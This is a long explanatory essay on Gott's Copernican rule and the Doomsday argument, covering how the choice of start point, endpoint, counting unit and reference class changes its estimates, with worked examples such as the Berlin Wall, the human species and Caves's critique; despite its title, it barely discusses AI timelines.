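# How definitions of the start, the end and the reference class change Copernican estimates of AI timelines

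## How a Copernican estimate works and what must be defined first

A Copernican estimate predicts how much longer something will last using only how long it has lasted so far. The name comes from the Copernican principle, the working assumption in astronomy that our place in the universe is not special. The estimate extends that assumption to the moment at which we observe something. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, published the method in 1993 and applied it to the survival of the human species, among other things. Philosophers were already discussing the Doomsday argument, a closely related argument that starts from the number of humans born so far. Other writers have since used the same reasoning to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can, though exact definitions differ. The arithmetic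 is short, but it is hard to decide when the thing began, what would end it, what to count, and whom to count as an observer like ourselves.

### The Berlin Wall and Gott's rule

Gott first used the method in the summer of 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall on holiday. The Wall was then eight years old. According to *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997), he had no special knowledge of East-West relations and had not timed his visit to see the Wall go up or come down. He therefore gave himself a 50% chance of seeing it somewhere in the middle two quarters of its existence. At the beginning of that stretch, a quarter of the Wall's life is past and three quarters remain, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, its future is a third as long as its past. With a past of eight years, that gives a range of 2⅔ to 24 more years, which Gott predicted to a friend. The Wall came down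 in November 1989, twenty years later.

The 50% is a success rate over all the moments when someone might have visited the Wall. The Wall stood for about 28 years, so the middle half of its life ran from year 7 to year 21. Any visitor who did Gott's calculation during those fourteen years would have been right, and any who did it in the first or last seven years would have been wrong. Gott visited in year eight, just inside the middle half. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, accepts that the 50% holds over all possible visits but denies that it still holds for a visitor who already knows the Wall's age.

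*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) sets out the general rule's three steps in their shortest form. Suppose a thing has present age a and total duration T. If the moment of observation is not special, the fraction a/T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that it is at most X is X. This is also the probability that T is at least a/X. Setting X equal to 1/(1 + Y) shows that the remaining duration is at least Y times the age with probability 1/(1 + Y). If Y times the age is x years, the thing lasts at least x more years with probability a/(a + x), so it ends within the next x years with probability x/(a + x), which is Gott's rule.

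| Time from now, as a multiple of the age | Probability that the end has come | For the Wall in 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/39 | 2.5% | 75 days |
| 1/3 | 25% | 2⅔ years |
| 1 | 50% | 8 years |
| 3 | 75% | 24 years |
| 9 | 90% | 72 years |
| 39 | 97.5% | 312 years |

The median remaining duration equals the age, a. Gott's 50% interval runs from a/3 to 3a. In his later work he prefers a 95% interval, which leaves out the first and last fortieth of the thing's life and runs from a/39 to 39a.

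The probability depends only on the ratio of x to a. Halving the age halves every figure in the right-hand column, so people who disagree about when something began will disagree about the whole forecast. The rule also gives a lot of probability to very long futures, including a one-in-ten chance that the remaining duration is more than nine times the present age. The tail is heavy enough to make the average remaining duration infinite, so only medians and intervals are worth quoting.

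The same formula applies to waiting for an event, because a wait also has a duration. In October 1999, as Gott recounts in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), a reporter asked him when the Dow Jones average would next break its record for a one-day fall. The record had stood for 723 days, so Gott answered with 95% confidence that either it would be broken between 7 November 1999 and the end of 2076, or people would stop recording the average. It was broken on 14 April 2000. Estimates of when AGI will arrive have the same form, but they are harder to set up because there is no earlier arrival of AGI from which to measure the wait, as there was with the Dow record.

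### The same rule from a prior

The rule also follows from Bayes's theorem, in which we multiply the probability of a hypothesis before an observation (the prior) by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). Here, each hypothesis is a possible total duration T.

Gott uses a prior proportional to 1/T, a vague prior meant to express ignorance of the scale of T. It gives the same weight to a duration between one and two years as to one between ten and twenty. The likelihood assumes that the thing lasts T years in all and that the observer arrives at a random moment in that span. The chance of observing it at age a is then proportional to 1/T if T is at least a, and zero if T is smaller. The product of the prior and the likelihood is therefore proportional to 1/T² for T above a. The area under 1/T² from a upwards is 1/a, so dividing by it gives the probability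 distribution a/T² for every T above a. The probability that T exceeds a + x is then a/(a + x), which is Gott's rule again.

Gott illustrates this with a problem from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller changes trains in a foreign town of unknown size, and the first tram he sees is number 100. He wants to estimate how many trams the town has, assuming they are numbered consecutively from 1. With the vague prior, there is a 50% chance that the town has 200 or more trams and a 10% chance that it has 1,000 or more. The formula works as it did for the Wall's years, even though the traveller's random position is in a series of trams rather than in time.

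The Bayesian version shows that the bare rule assumes a 1/T prior. Someone with real information about how long such things last would use that instead and get a different answer. Caves concludes that the rule suits only phenomena with no identifiable time scale. Gott replies that he uses the vague prior because he does not know the time scale, not because he thinks none exists.

### Urns, births and two assumptions about observers

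The Doomsday argument uses the likelihood step without needing any particular prior. Gott explains it with two urns, an example he adapted from the philosopher John Leslie. The first urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the second holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random, draw a ball at random, and get number 7. The chance of drawing that number was 1 in 10 from the first urn and 1 in 1,000 from the second. Since you were equally likely to pick either urn, the odds are now 100 to 1 that you picked the first.

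The same reasoning applies if the balls are human births, the urns are hypotheses about how many humans there will ever be, and your number is your place in the order of births. A low number shifts the odds towards the smaller total by a factor that doesn't depend on what the odds were before. Leslie, who first set the argument out clearly in print, and the physicist Brandon Carter, who thought of it earlier, did not claim that this makes the smaller total probable, since that also depends on the odds beforehand. If the large urn had been a thousand times likelier before the draw, it would still be ten times likelier afterwards.

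We were not drawn from an urn, so applying the same reasoning to our place in the order of births requires a further premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied one, now usually known by his name for it, the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA as he first formulates it in *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002), you should reason as if you were randomly selected from the actual observers in your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers (or moments of observation) from which it is right to treat yourself as a random draw. SSA is a rule for assigning probabilities when you know how many observers of each kind a hypothesis implies.

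The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the further rule that your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. It cancels the urn result. Suppose a species will consist of either 10 people or 1,000, with even odds, and you learn that you are the seventh. Under SSA alone, the odds become 100 to 1 for the small species. Adding SIA means that your existence first favours the large species by 100 to 1, so learning that you are the seventh brings the odds back to even. Bostrom rejects SIA but agrees that accepting it defeats the Doomsday argument.

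### Four choices

A Copernican estimate needs a start point, an endpoint, a counting unit and a reference class before it can be calculated. An invented example shows the role of each.

In 2020 a visitor hears a small town's choir. Some friends founded it in 1980, and it took its present name in 2000. It gave one concert a year for its first twenty years and nine a year after that, 200 in all. The present conductor took over in 2015. The visitor counts in years from 1980 and takes the choir's last concert as its end. The choir is 40 years old, so by Gott's rule it has an even chance of lasting until 2060 and a 10/50, or 20%, chance of being gone by 2030.

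The start point is the date or event from which past duration is counted. If the visitor thinks the friends singing together were not yet this choir, and counts from the year it took its name, the choir's age drops to 20. This change of definition alone moves the median end from 2060 to 2040 and raises the chance of an end by 2030 to 33%.

The effect of the endpoint, the event that would count as the end, is harder to see because the formula has no term for it. Suppose a merger with the choir of the next town would also count. The age is still 40, so Gott's rule still puts the median at 2060. But if there is more than a negligible chance of a merger happening first, the median for "the last concert or a merger, whichever comes first" must be earlier than the median for the last concert alone. The rule gives the same date for both, so what the date refers to depends entirely on which endpoint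 was chosen. The endpoint can also change the age, because whatever would count as an end in the future has to count as one in the past too. If the visitor holds that a choir under a new conductor is a new choir, then the present one dates from 2015, which makes it five years old, with a 67% chance of ending by 2030.

Gott makes decisions like these in his own forecasts. In *A grim reckoning*, he predicts up to 1,248 more years of human spaceflight, counting only active years. Spaceflight can therefore stop and resume without ending the period he is forecasting, and the idle years are left out of the total. For longevity in general, Gott defines the end as the point when the thing ceases to exist or when nobody is left to observe it.

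The counting unit is the scale on which we assume our position is random. The visitor hears the choir at a concert, so she may well assume that she is at a random concert rather than in a random year. In that case the choir's age is 200 concerts, and the median forecast is 200 more. At nine a year, those would take about 22 years, compared with 40 if we count in years. The chance that the choir ends by 2030, 90 concerts from now, is 90/290, or 31%. The two units would give the same date if the pace of concerts were steady, but it has increased.

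The reference class is the set of people the visitor might have been. Suppose the choir has sung to 10,000 people so far, all in the town hall, and has only two possible futures, which she thinks equally likely. Either it disbands tonight, or it leaves the hall and continues online, where another 90,000 people will hear it. If her reference class includes the online listeners, who may never exist, then only one in ten of its members sat in the hall if the choir continues, compared with all of them if it disbands. Finding herself in the hall is then 10 to 1 evidence that the choir is about to disband, which raises her probability that tonight is the end from 50% to 91%. If her reference class excludes online listeners, all its members sat in the hall in either case, and her probability stays at 50%.

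Bostrom makes the same point with a coin toss and two rooms. Room 1 contains a man however the coin lands, and Room 2 is occupied only if it lands heads. The man in Room 1 knows which room he is in. If the occupant of Room 2 would be another man, SSA tells the man in Room 1 to assign heads a probability of 1/3. If it would be a rock, the probability is 1/2, because rocks are not observers and he could not have been one. So the reference class matters when rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, even to someone who knows he is not one of the disputed members. Rocks, plants and bacteria are easy to exclude. Bostrom's unclear cases include Neanderthals, gifted chimpanzees, superintelligent computers and posthumans. For the last two, he leaves open whether an intellect could be too clever to belong.

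### The wedding guest

A Copernican estimate assumes that the observer's timing is unrelated to the stage the thing has reached. Gott's standard exception is a wedding. Guests cannot use the formula to forecast how long the marriage will last, because they are there to witness its beginning. Three hours after the vows, the formula would give a 50% chance that the couple will part within the next three hours and a 97.5% chance that they will part within five days.

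The rule can be applied to a marriage, though not from a wedding guest's vantage point. Gott applies it to the marriage of the Prince and Princess of Wales as of 27 May 1993, the day his original paper came out, because that date had no connection with their marriage. They had been married for 11.8 years by then and divorced 3.26 years later, well inside the 95% interval. Similarly, *A grim reckoning* invites readers to forecast their own relationships from the day the magazine reaches them. Gott also excludes the universe as a whole, because intelligent observers appeared only long after it began and so could not have found themselves at a random point in its history.

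These examples don't provide a test, and Bostrom complains that Gott never discusses in any detail when the argument applies in practice. People who look at something because it has just started will get forecasts that are too short, while those who look because it is in trouble and near its end will get forecasts that are too long. The choice of start point can introduce the same problem unnoticed. Somebody who becomes interested in a subject because of a recent event, and then counts its age from that event, is in much the same position as the guest.

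### Reference class and comparison class

Forecasters often use "reference class" to mean a set of similar past cases whose outcomes serve as a base rate. *Comparison class* is a clearer name for that. Its members are useful because we know how long they lasted. A reference class in Bostrom's sense instead consists of observers or moments in their lives, and some of those observers may not have been born yet.

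Gott used both kinds of reasoning on Bill Clinton, who on 27 May 1993 had been president for 127 days. The Copernican estimate used only those 127 days and gave between 3 and 4,953 more days in office at 95% confidence. For the other estimate, Gott compared Clinton with earlier presidents, excluding the one whose term had been shorter than 127 days, and got a range of 72 to 4,295 days. He narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days by adding the constitutional limit of two terms, the dates on which terms end, and the historical odds of re-election, death or removal. Clinton left office 2,795 days after 27 May 1993, which was within all three ranges and one day below the upper limit of the narrowest.

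Choosing a comparison class is difficult in its own way, because one has to decide which past cases are similar enough, and working out who counts as an observer will not settle that. Gott accepts that a good comparison class may well do better than his formula, since it uses more data. He proposes the Copernican estimate for cases that have no such record. His main example is the human race, because we have no figures on how long other intelligent species last.

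## Gott's estimate for Homo sapiens and the date at which humanity began

Gott takes *Homo sapiens* to be about 200,000 years old. He divides and multiplies that age by 39 to forecast, with 95% confidence, that the species will last at least another 5,100 years but less than another 7.8 million. His original paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), gives a total lifespan of 0.2 million to 8 million years, assuming only that you are a random intelligent observer. The same rule gives a median of another 200,000 years and a 0.05% chance (100/200,100) that the species will end within the next century.

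Gott compares his estimate with the record of mammal species, which last 2 million years on average. If we treated ourselves as a random mammal species facing a constant risk of extinction, we would expect, with 95% confidence, to last another 50,000 to 7.4 million years. Gott calls the similarity to his own range sobering, since he used no facts about mammals to reach it. But only the upper limits are close. His lower limit is a tenth of the mammal one, and his chance of extinction in the next century is ten times the 0.005% implied by a constant risk with a mean of 2 million years. The similarity of the upper limits also depends on his counting from the origin of *Homo sapiens*. If he had counted from the origin of the genus *Homo*, his upper limit would have been 109 million years.

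### Other starting dates

Even the age of the species is uncertain. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites two finds of anatomically modern humans, one from Ethiopia dated to about 195,000 years ago and one from Morocco dated to about 315,000, though the Moroccan fossil may have a more primitive braincase. The paper places our split from the Neanderthals 588,000 years ago and the emergence of *Homo* 2 million years ago. The oldest fossil usually assigned to the genus, a partial jaw from Ethiopia, is about 2.8 million years old. Others might say that humanity in the sense that matters began with farming, about 12,000 years ago, or with industry, about 250 years ago. Someone worried about self-destruction might count from 1945, 81 years before 2026.

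| Start point | Age in years | 95% range for the years remaining | Chance of an end within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genus *Homo* | 2.8 million | 72,000 to 109 million | 0.004% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 15,000 to 23 million | 0.017% |
| Early *Homo sapiens* fossils | 300,000 | 7,700 to 11.7 million | 0.033% |
| Gott's figure for *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million | 0.05% |
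| Farming | 12,000 | 308 to 468,000 | 0.8% |
| Industry | 250 | 6 to 9,750 | 29% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 2 to 3,159 | 55% |

The last column varies by a factor of about 15,000, mostly because of different definitions of what began, with disagreements about fossils accounting for little of the variation. Moving the origin of the species from 200,000 to 300,000 years ago lowers the chance of an end this century from 0.05% to 0.033%, a difference that would change few people's decisions.

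Gott's wording leaves some room for a different start date. He usually speaks of an intelligent species, meaning one able to reason abstractly and to ask how long it will last. Skulls can show when human anatomy appeared, but they are much weaker evidence of when people began to ask such questions. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors mention signs of artwork and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, while in Europe and western Asia modern behaviour became widespread only about 45,000 years ago. An age of 45,000 years would give a 0.22% chance of humanity ending within a century, more than four times Gott's figure. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott also refers to our "intelligent lineage", a phrase that could include species before *Homo sapiens* and intelligent machines after it.

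### One event with two probabilities

A case from Gott's tests shows why the seven figures in the last column of the table can't all be rival estimates of the chance that humanity ends this century.

Gott applied his rule to the reign of Elizabeth II as of 27 May 1993, when she was 67.1 years old and had been queen for 41.3 years. The rule gave her reign a 33% chance of ending within twenty years and her life a 23% chance. If she was certain never to abdicate, her death would end both, and the rule would give one event two probabilities. A bookmaker could profit from anyone who accepted both probabilities by selling them a ticket for £33 that paid £100 if the queen died by May 2013, then buying an identical ticket back for £23. They would lose £10 whether or not she died by then.

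The same problem arises whenever two spans with different starts must end together. If their ages are a and b, the rule gives the probability of ending within the next x years as x/(a + x) for one and x/(b + x) for the other, and these are equal only if a equals b. So for any endpoint, at most one start point can be right.

If the queen might have abdicated, the contradiction goes away. The 33% is the chance that by 2013 she would have died or given up the throne, the 23% is the chance that she would have died, and the remaining ten points are the chance that she would be alive and retired. These figures are not necessarily believable, since they imply a one-in-ten chance that she would have retired, and nobody has looked at her views on abdication.

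Most rows of the table avoid the problem in this way. The age of nuclear weapons would end if people abolished the weapons, forgot how to make them, or died out. The 55% covers all of these outcomes, so someone who also accepts 0.05% for the extinction of the species must attribute nearly all of the 55% to futures in which people survive without the weapons. The philosopher Bradley Monton makes a forecast about technology, which has existed for less time than the species, in a remark quoted in *Odds on the Human Future* (2007), a post on the deep-space exploration site Centauri Dreams. He argues that technology hasn't been around very long, so in the absence of other evidence we should expect it not to last very long in the future. People could outlive technology even if he is right.

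The rows for the genus and the species are harder to reconcile. *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving species of *Homo*, so if it dies out without a successor, the genus dies with it. The rule gives the species a 0.05% chance of ending this century and the genus 0.004%. Both can be right only if about thirteen-fourteenths of the risk to our species is the risk that another species of *Homo* will replace it. Evolution is too slow for that to happen within a century, barring deliberate genetic alteration. The two endpoints are therefore practically the same event over that period, and the rule's estimates for them are inconsistent by a factor of fourteen.

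The conflict comes from moving the start, not from the passage of time alone. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, check this with the example of a geyser that has been spouting for ten minutes. The rule gives it a 1/2 chance of reaching twenty minutes and a 1/4 chance of reaching forty. If it reaches twenty, we can apply the rule to the new age, which gives a 1/2 chance of reaching forty. Or we can update the original forecast on the geyser's survival to twenty minutes, dividing 1/4 by 1/2, which also gives 1/2. So the rule is consistent as long as we measure age from the same start.

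### The missing prior

The physicist Carlton Caves began from a letter that P. Buch published in *Nature* in 1994. Buch objected that Gott's original argument has no prior. Gott derives the chances of an unknown duration from the chances of a random visit, without asking how likely the various durations were to begin with.

Caves uses some examples where we do have a prior. An atom in an excited state decays at random, after 20 minutes on average, and has already been excited for 15 minutes. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of surviving at least another hour. The true figure is 5%, whatever the atom's age, because its chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't change as it gets older. In a second example, you come across a woman's fiftieth birthday party by chance. The rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

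Gott accepts the point about the atom when the decay rate is known, but says his method is for decays of unknown rate. He also prefers life tables to his own rule for predicting a person's lifetime. He and Caves therefore largely agree that we should use better information when we have it. Their dispute is over Caves's more general result, which applies even where we have no such tables.

### What we learn from the age

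Suppose two cafés open in a city every year, one that will last exactly ten years and one that will last exactly a hundred. At any time, 10 short-lived cafés and 100 long-lived ones are open. If you walk into one at random, the odds are 10 to 1 that it is long-lived, because long-lived cafés stay open ten times as long. If the owner then tells you that the café is five years old, the odds become even, as they are among newly opened cafés, because the city has just one five-year-old café of each kind. If the owner had said fifteen years, you would have known that the café was long-lived. Knowing the age rules out shorter durations and otherwise gives the same odds as on opening day.

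In Caves's general version, w(T) is the prior distribution of total durations. Finding the thing in progress multiplies w(T) by T, since something that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to be going on when we look. Learning its age a then multiplies by 1/T for every T above a. The two factors cancel, leaving w(T) with the durations below a removed. Gott's calculation applies the 1/T but not the T. In the city example, it would turn even odds into 10 to 1 in favor of the short-lived café. Multiplying by T resembles the correction that the self-indication assumption makes to the urn argument.

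On this accounting, Gott's rule is correct only if w(T) is proportional to 1/T², which implies that the yearly chance of ending at any age is one divided by that age. If humanity began 200,000 years ago, the yearly risk is 1 in 200,000 now and was 1 in 100,000 when the species was half as old. With a start date of 1945, the yearly risk is about 1 in 81 now. The start date is therefore also the date from which the risk is assumed to have been falling.

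If Caves is right, the start point matters much less than the table suggests. Suppose we thought extinction had a one-in-a-million chance each year, regardless of the species' age. The chance over the next century would be 0.01%, and finding an older skull would not change it. The start point does matter if we have reason to think the risk changes with age, as it does for a new play that must survive its first reviews, or if we don't know the yearly risk and want to estimate it from how long we have survived. In both cases we need a reason to count from a particular date, and the Copernican principle doesn't provide one.

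Caves uses *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, to show how much such information can matter. Gott's rule gave the journal an even chance of publishing for at least another 123 years. If established journals fold at a constant rate and last another 60 years on average, the chance is 13%. If the rate falls as a journal ages but the 60-year scale still has some influence, one version of the calculation gives 31%. Caves doesn't insist on any of these numbers. He chose 60 years, roughly a human lifetime, to illustrate how to include a time scale rather than as a finding about journals.

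### Gott's reply and the two geysers

Gott agrees that the factors cancel for someone who has real statistics, but argues that they don't for someone who has none. He returns to the tram example, now set in the passenger's home town. More people live in large towns, so the chance that a passenger comes from a given town is proportional to its size n. If the passenger knew how town sizes were distributed, this factor of n would cancel the 1/n chance of boarding tram 100, as Caves says. If he doesn't know the typical size of a town, Gott applies the vague prior to that as well. Averaging over all the possibilities then makes the distribution for home towns proportional to 1/n again, so nothing cancels the 1/n chance of boarding that tram.

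Caves's prior of 1/T², multiplied by T because we have found the thing in progress, is Gott's 1/T, so the two men agree on more than their tone suggests. They disagree about whether the vague prior should apply to all the cafés that ever open or only to those open now, and about whether we are ever ignorant enough to use it for either. Monton and Kierland think that rationality doesn't settle the first question. They find it reasonable to apply the vague prior to things that exist now, in which case it already includes the factor of T that Caves accuses Gott of omitting.

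Their case for doing so begins with a visitor who knows nothing about geysers. She sees two spouting, and clocks beside them show that one has been going for ten minutes and the other for ten years. Before she saw the clocks, she would have made the same forecast for both. Now she should expect the ten-year geyser to keep going for longer. She would hardly be surprised if the younger one stopped in front of her, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if she arrived just as the older one stopped.

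The philosopher Elliott Sober objects to forecasts of this sort, arguing that when we lack data we should go and get some. Monton and Kierland reply that we may not be able to, and that we can still have an opinion in the meantime. They admit that Sober's refusal to make any forecast is not irrational, but they think it would be very hard to maintain when faced with a geyser that has been spouting for millions of years.

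They call any change of opinion in which greater age leads us to expect a longer future a "Gott-like shift", and claim that such shifts are often reasonable even where Gott's exact formula is wrong. A couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than a couple married for weeks, but nobody should accept the chance the formula gives the first couple of another century or two together. For an adult's remaining lifespan, the shift goes the other way, because older adults have less time left. The forecast depends on the prior, and the vague prior is suitable only if, on learning that the minutes we had read on a clock were really years, we would keep the same number in our forecast and change only the unit.

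It is doubtful that the vague prior suits humanity, because we know roughly how long mammal species last and how long some of our closest relatives lasted. Gott uses it anyway because we have no figures for other intelligent species. That is a fair reason, but it depends on thinking of humanity as an intelligence rather than as a mammal. In that case, 200,000 years may be the wrong number to put into the formula, because it is how long skeletons like ours have existed. The visitor to the geysers doesn't have this problem, because each geyser has a clock beside it and nobody disputes what the clock is timing.

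### Shows, leaders and dogs

Gott thinks the strongest evidence for his formula is that its predictions have been correct. On 27 May 1993, the day his paper came out, he found 44 plays and musicals listed as running in New York and telephoned each theatre to ask how long the show had been open. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the formula's 95% limits, and the four still running had already passed their lower limits. *Marisol* had been open for a week and ran for ten more days, while *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663.

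A larger test used the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same date. By July 2003, 295 of the forecasts had proved right, 17 had proved wrong and one was undecided. The success rate among the decided cases was 94.55%, very close to the predicted 95%.

Caves proposed testing Gott's rule on dogs, because their owners know their ages and the results would come fairly soon. He collected the birth dates of 24 dogs owned by members of his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, so the bets were very attractive to anyone who believed the rule. Gott replied that the formula applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. When he checked in April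 2000, all 24 were alive and past their lower limits. If none broke the longevity record for dogs, only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, could exceed their upper limits. He therefore expected the formula to succeed for between 22 and 24 of the dogs.

Gott's forecast works for a whole group, but Caves was right about the old dogs. If we pick a day without regard to a collection of things, about 95% of them will be in the middle 95% of their lives, whatever the prior, as Caves himself proves. The results for the shows and the leaders confirm only that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day for Broadway and for world politics. They don't show that the formula gives the right probability for one particular thing once we know its age. Gott reports that for everyone alive in 1993 the 95% forecast succeeds 96% of the time, but that it does best for the middle-aged and less well for the very young and the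 very old. For example, a day-old baby will almost certainly live longer than the forecast's upper limit of 39 more days.

The 95% interval is also very wide, since its upper limit is 1,521 times its lower one. In 1996 Gott gave 95% odds that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win it again between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Caves calculates that they had a 10% chance of winning by then under Gott's rule, compared with 26% if every club has an equal chance each year. One title proves little, but it shows that an outcome can fall within Gott's interval even when a very simple alternative would have given a better forecast.

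These results are also hard to apply to humanity because its starting date, unlike a show's opening night, is not on record. Suppose we forecast when a musical will close by counting from the day its present star joined the cast. If the musical runs for eighteen years and changes its star every January, the star has never been there for more than a year, so the rule always gives at least an even chance that the show will close within a year. That forecast would be right in the last year and badly wrong for most of the other seventeen. It fails because the latest change of star is always recent. Someone who dates humanity from 1945 may be making the same mistake, since at most times in recent history some momentous event has been within living memory.

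Gott's tests therefore support the formula for things whose start and end belong together and whose start we did not choose for being recent. They don't show which start belongs with the end of humanity. We also have only one humanity, so we can't try several start points and see which gives a 95% success rate.

### Survival time as evidence about natural risks

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also start from how long humanity has lasted, but they do not assume that we live at a random moment. They ask which yearly risks of natural extinction would make our survival so far unlikely. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). The chance of surviving 200,000 years is one in ten when μ is 1 in 87,000, and one in a million when μ is 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.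 Their calculation covers all natural hazards, including unknown ones.

| Start point | Survival time in years | Yearly risk that gives a 1-in-10 chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that gives a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, earlier estimate | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
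| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These bounds are as sensitive to the start point as Gott's forecasts are, since ten times the age gives a bound ten times lower. But bounds from different start points don't contradict each other. A yearly risk below 1 in 870,000 is also below 1 in 87,000, so someone who accepts only the shorter record reaches a weaker but compatible conclusion. Gott's forecasts do conflict, because his rule gives a different exact probability for each start point and at most one can be right.

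The survival method and Gott's rule differ most when the start is recent. For the 81 years since 1945, the survival method's one-in-ten test rules out only yearly risks above about 1 in 35. This tells us almost nothing, which seems right for so short a record. Gott's rule gives a 55% chance of an end within a century from the same 81 years, because it treats a short record as evidence of danger rather than as weak evidence of safety, as the survival method does.

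Under this method, a stretch of the past is useful if the natural risks then were at least as great as they are now, because surviving a greater risk is evidence about a smaller one. By this test, the choice between 200,000 and 315,000 years hardly depends on whether the Moroccan skull is classified as *Homo sapiens*, since its owner faced much the same risks from asteroids and volcanoes. Using the 2 million years of the genus *Homo* is more questionable, because counting the survival of the genus as one success leaves out the species that went extinct. These include *Homo habilis*, which lasted about 700,000 years, and *Homo erectus*, which lasted over 1.7 million.

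Survivorship is a more serious worry. If species always take a long time to become able to study their own past, every species that does so will find a long record behind it, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this by adding a step that humans had to complete before they could make scientific observations. If the step can happen early by luck, the bounds barely move. Even when it is extremely unlikely in any given year, the one-in-ten bound rises by less than a factor of two and the one-in-a-million bound by a factor of about 1.2. The bounds change little because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly and would therefore see a short past.

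The bounds fail only if the step takes a nearly fixed time. If becoming an observer took at least 195,000 years, a record of 200,000 years would contain just 5,000 years of evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible and point to the gap of more than 100,000 years between the first signs of modern behaviour in Africa and its spread in Europe. This gap suggests that the timing was flexible, although all these people belonged to one species and shared the same earlier history.

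They also check their figures against evidence that depends less on our own survival. The highest rate they quote for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well inside the bounds for *Homo sapiens*. Large asteroids strike too rarely to conflict with those bounds. Large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, happening every 17,000 years by one estimate. If each one caused human extinction, the annual risk from eruptions alone would be about five times the one-in-ten bound of 1 in 87,000. But the largest eruption of the past 2 million years was 74,000 years ago, and most of our great-ape relatives show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

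None of this puts an upper bound on the risks that people have created. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Even if a nuclear war had only a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their highest bound on the annual natural risk.

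## Counting births instead of years

Gott's rule gives a species 200,000 years old a 0.05% chance of ending within a century. That calculation gives a year in the Stone Age, when perhaps a million people were alive, the same weight as a year now, when more than eight billion are. The Doomsday argument counts births instead, which gives every person the same weight. On present estimates of past births, the same rule gives about a 10% chance of ending within a century.

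### Two totals and a prior

Carter and Leslie's argument compares hypotheses about how many humans there will ever be. Bostrom illustrates it with two totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion, though many others are possible.

We first give each total number of births a prior probability based on what we know about nuclear war, disease, asteroids and other risks, ignoring our own place in the order of births. In Bostrom's example, the smaller total gets 5% and the larger 95%.

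Then we ask how likely our own place is under each hypothesis. SSA tells us to reason as if we were random humans. The chance of having any particular place is 1 in 200 billion if the total is 200 billion, and 1 in 200 trillion if it is 200 trillion. Our place comes early enough to exist in both cases, but it is a thousand times likelier under the smaller total. (Accepting SIA would cancel this factor, as it does with the urns.)

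Finally, we multiply the prior odds by the factor of a thousand. Odds of 5 to 95 become 5,000 to 95, or about 53 to 1, so the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to 98%.

Bostrom put us at about the 60 billionth human birth, but any place below 200 billion would give the same 98%, because the shift depends only on the ratio between the two totals. Leslie argued that if humans are going to spread through the galaxy, he might well be among the first 0.00001% of them to live, but if they are about to die out, he is a fairly typical human. He thought we should prefer to see ourselves as typical when we have no evidence to the contrary.

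### A shift in the odds

Gott's rule doesn't use prior probabilities such as the 5% and the 95%, which Bostrom considers a crucial flaw. In his example, a member of a gang plotting to blow up Stonehenge, with the explosives already in the truck, should not forecast the monument's future from its age of nearly 4,000 years. Carter and Leslie's argument takes such knowledge into account through the prior. If our evidence put the probability of the smaller total at one in a million, the same thousandfold shift would raise it only to about one in a thousand.

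Leslie adds that we can improve our prospects, for example by pursuing nuclear disarmament or watching for objects on a collision course with Earth, because reducing these risks lowers the prior probability of an early end. Gott's rule would give the same estimate whether or not we did so.

With the vague prior, Carter and Leslie's argument gives the same result as Gott's rule, but with births in place of years. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, reaches the same distribution by treating humanity as one of many civilisations whose sizes vary enormously.

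Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, objects to comparing two exact totals, because countless nearby totals could also be true. He instead compares a band of totals from 10¹¹ to 10¹² with a band from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸. He gives every exact total the same prior, adds up the likelihoods in each band, and gets 2.303 for both. He concludes that our place in the birth order gives no information about the total, except that the total cannot be smaller than our place. However, the upper band contains a million times as many totals, so his equal priors made it a million times more likely to begin with. The bands end up equal because the argument shifted the odds towards the lower band by a factor of a million. Someone who started by thinking the two bands equally likely would now favour the lower one by a million to one.

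The step that uses SSA is more open to doubt. We can draw a ball from an urn and, before looking at its number, agree that it has a 1 in 10 chance of being number 7 if the urn holds ten balls. But we have never known about nuclear weapons and asteroids while having no idea of our place among human births, so it is harder to say what we would have thought in that position.

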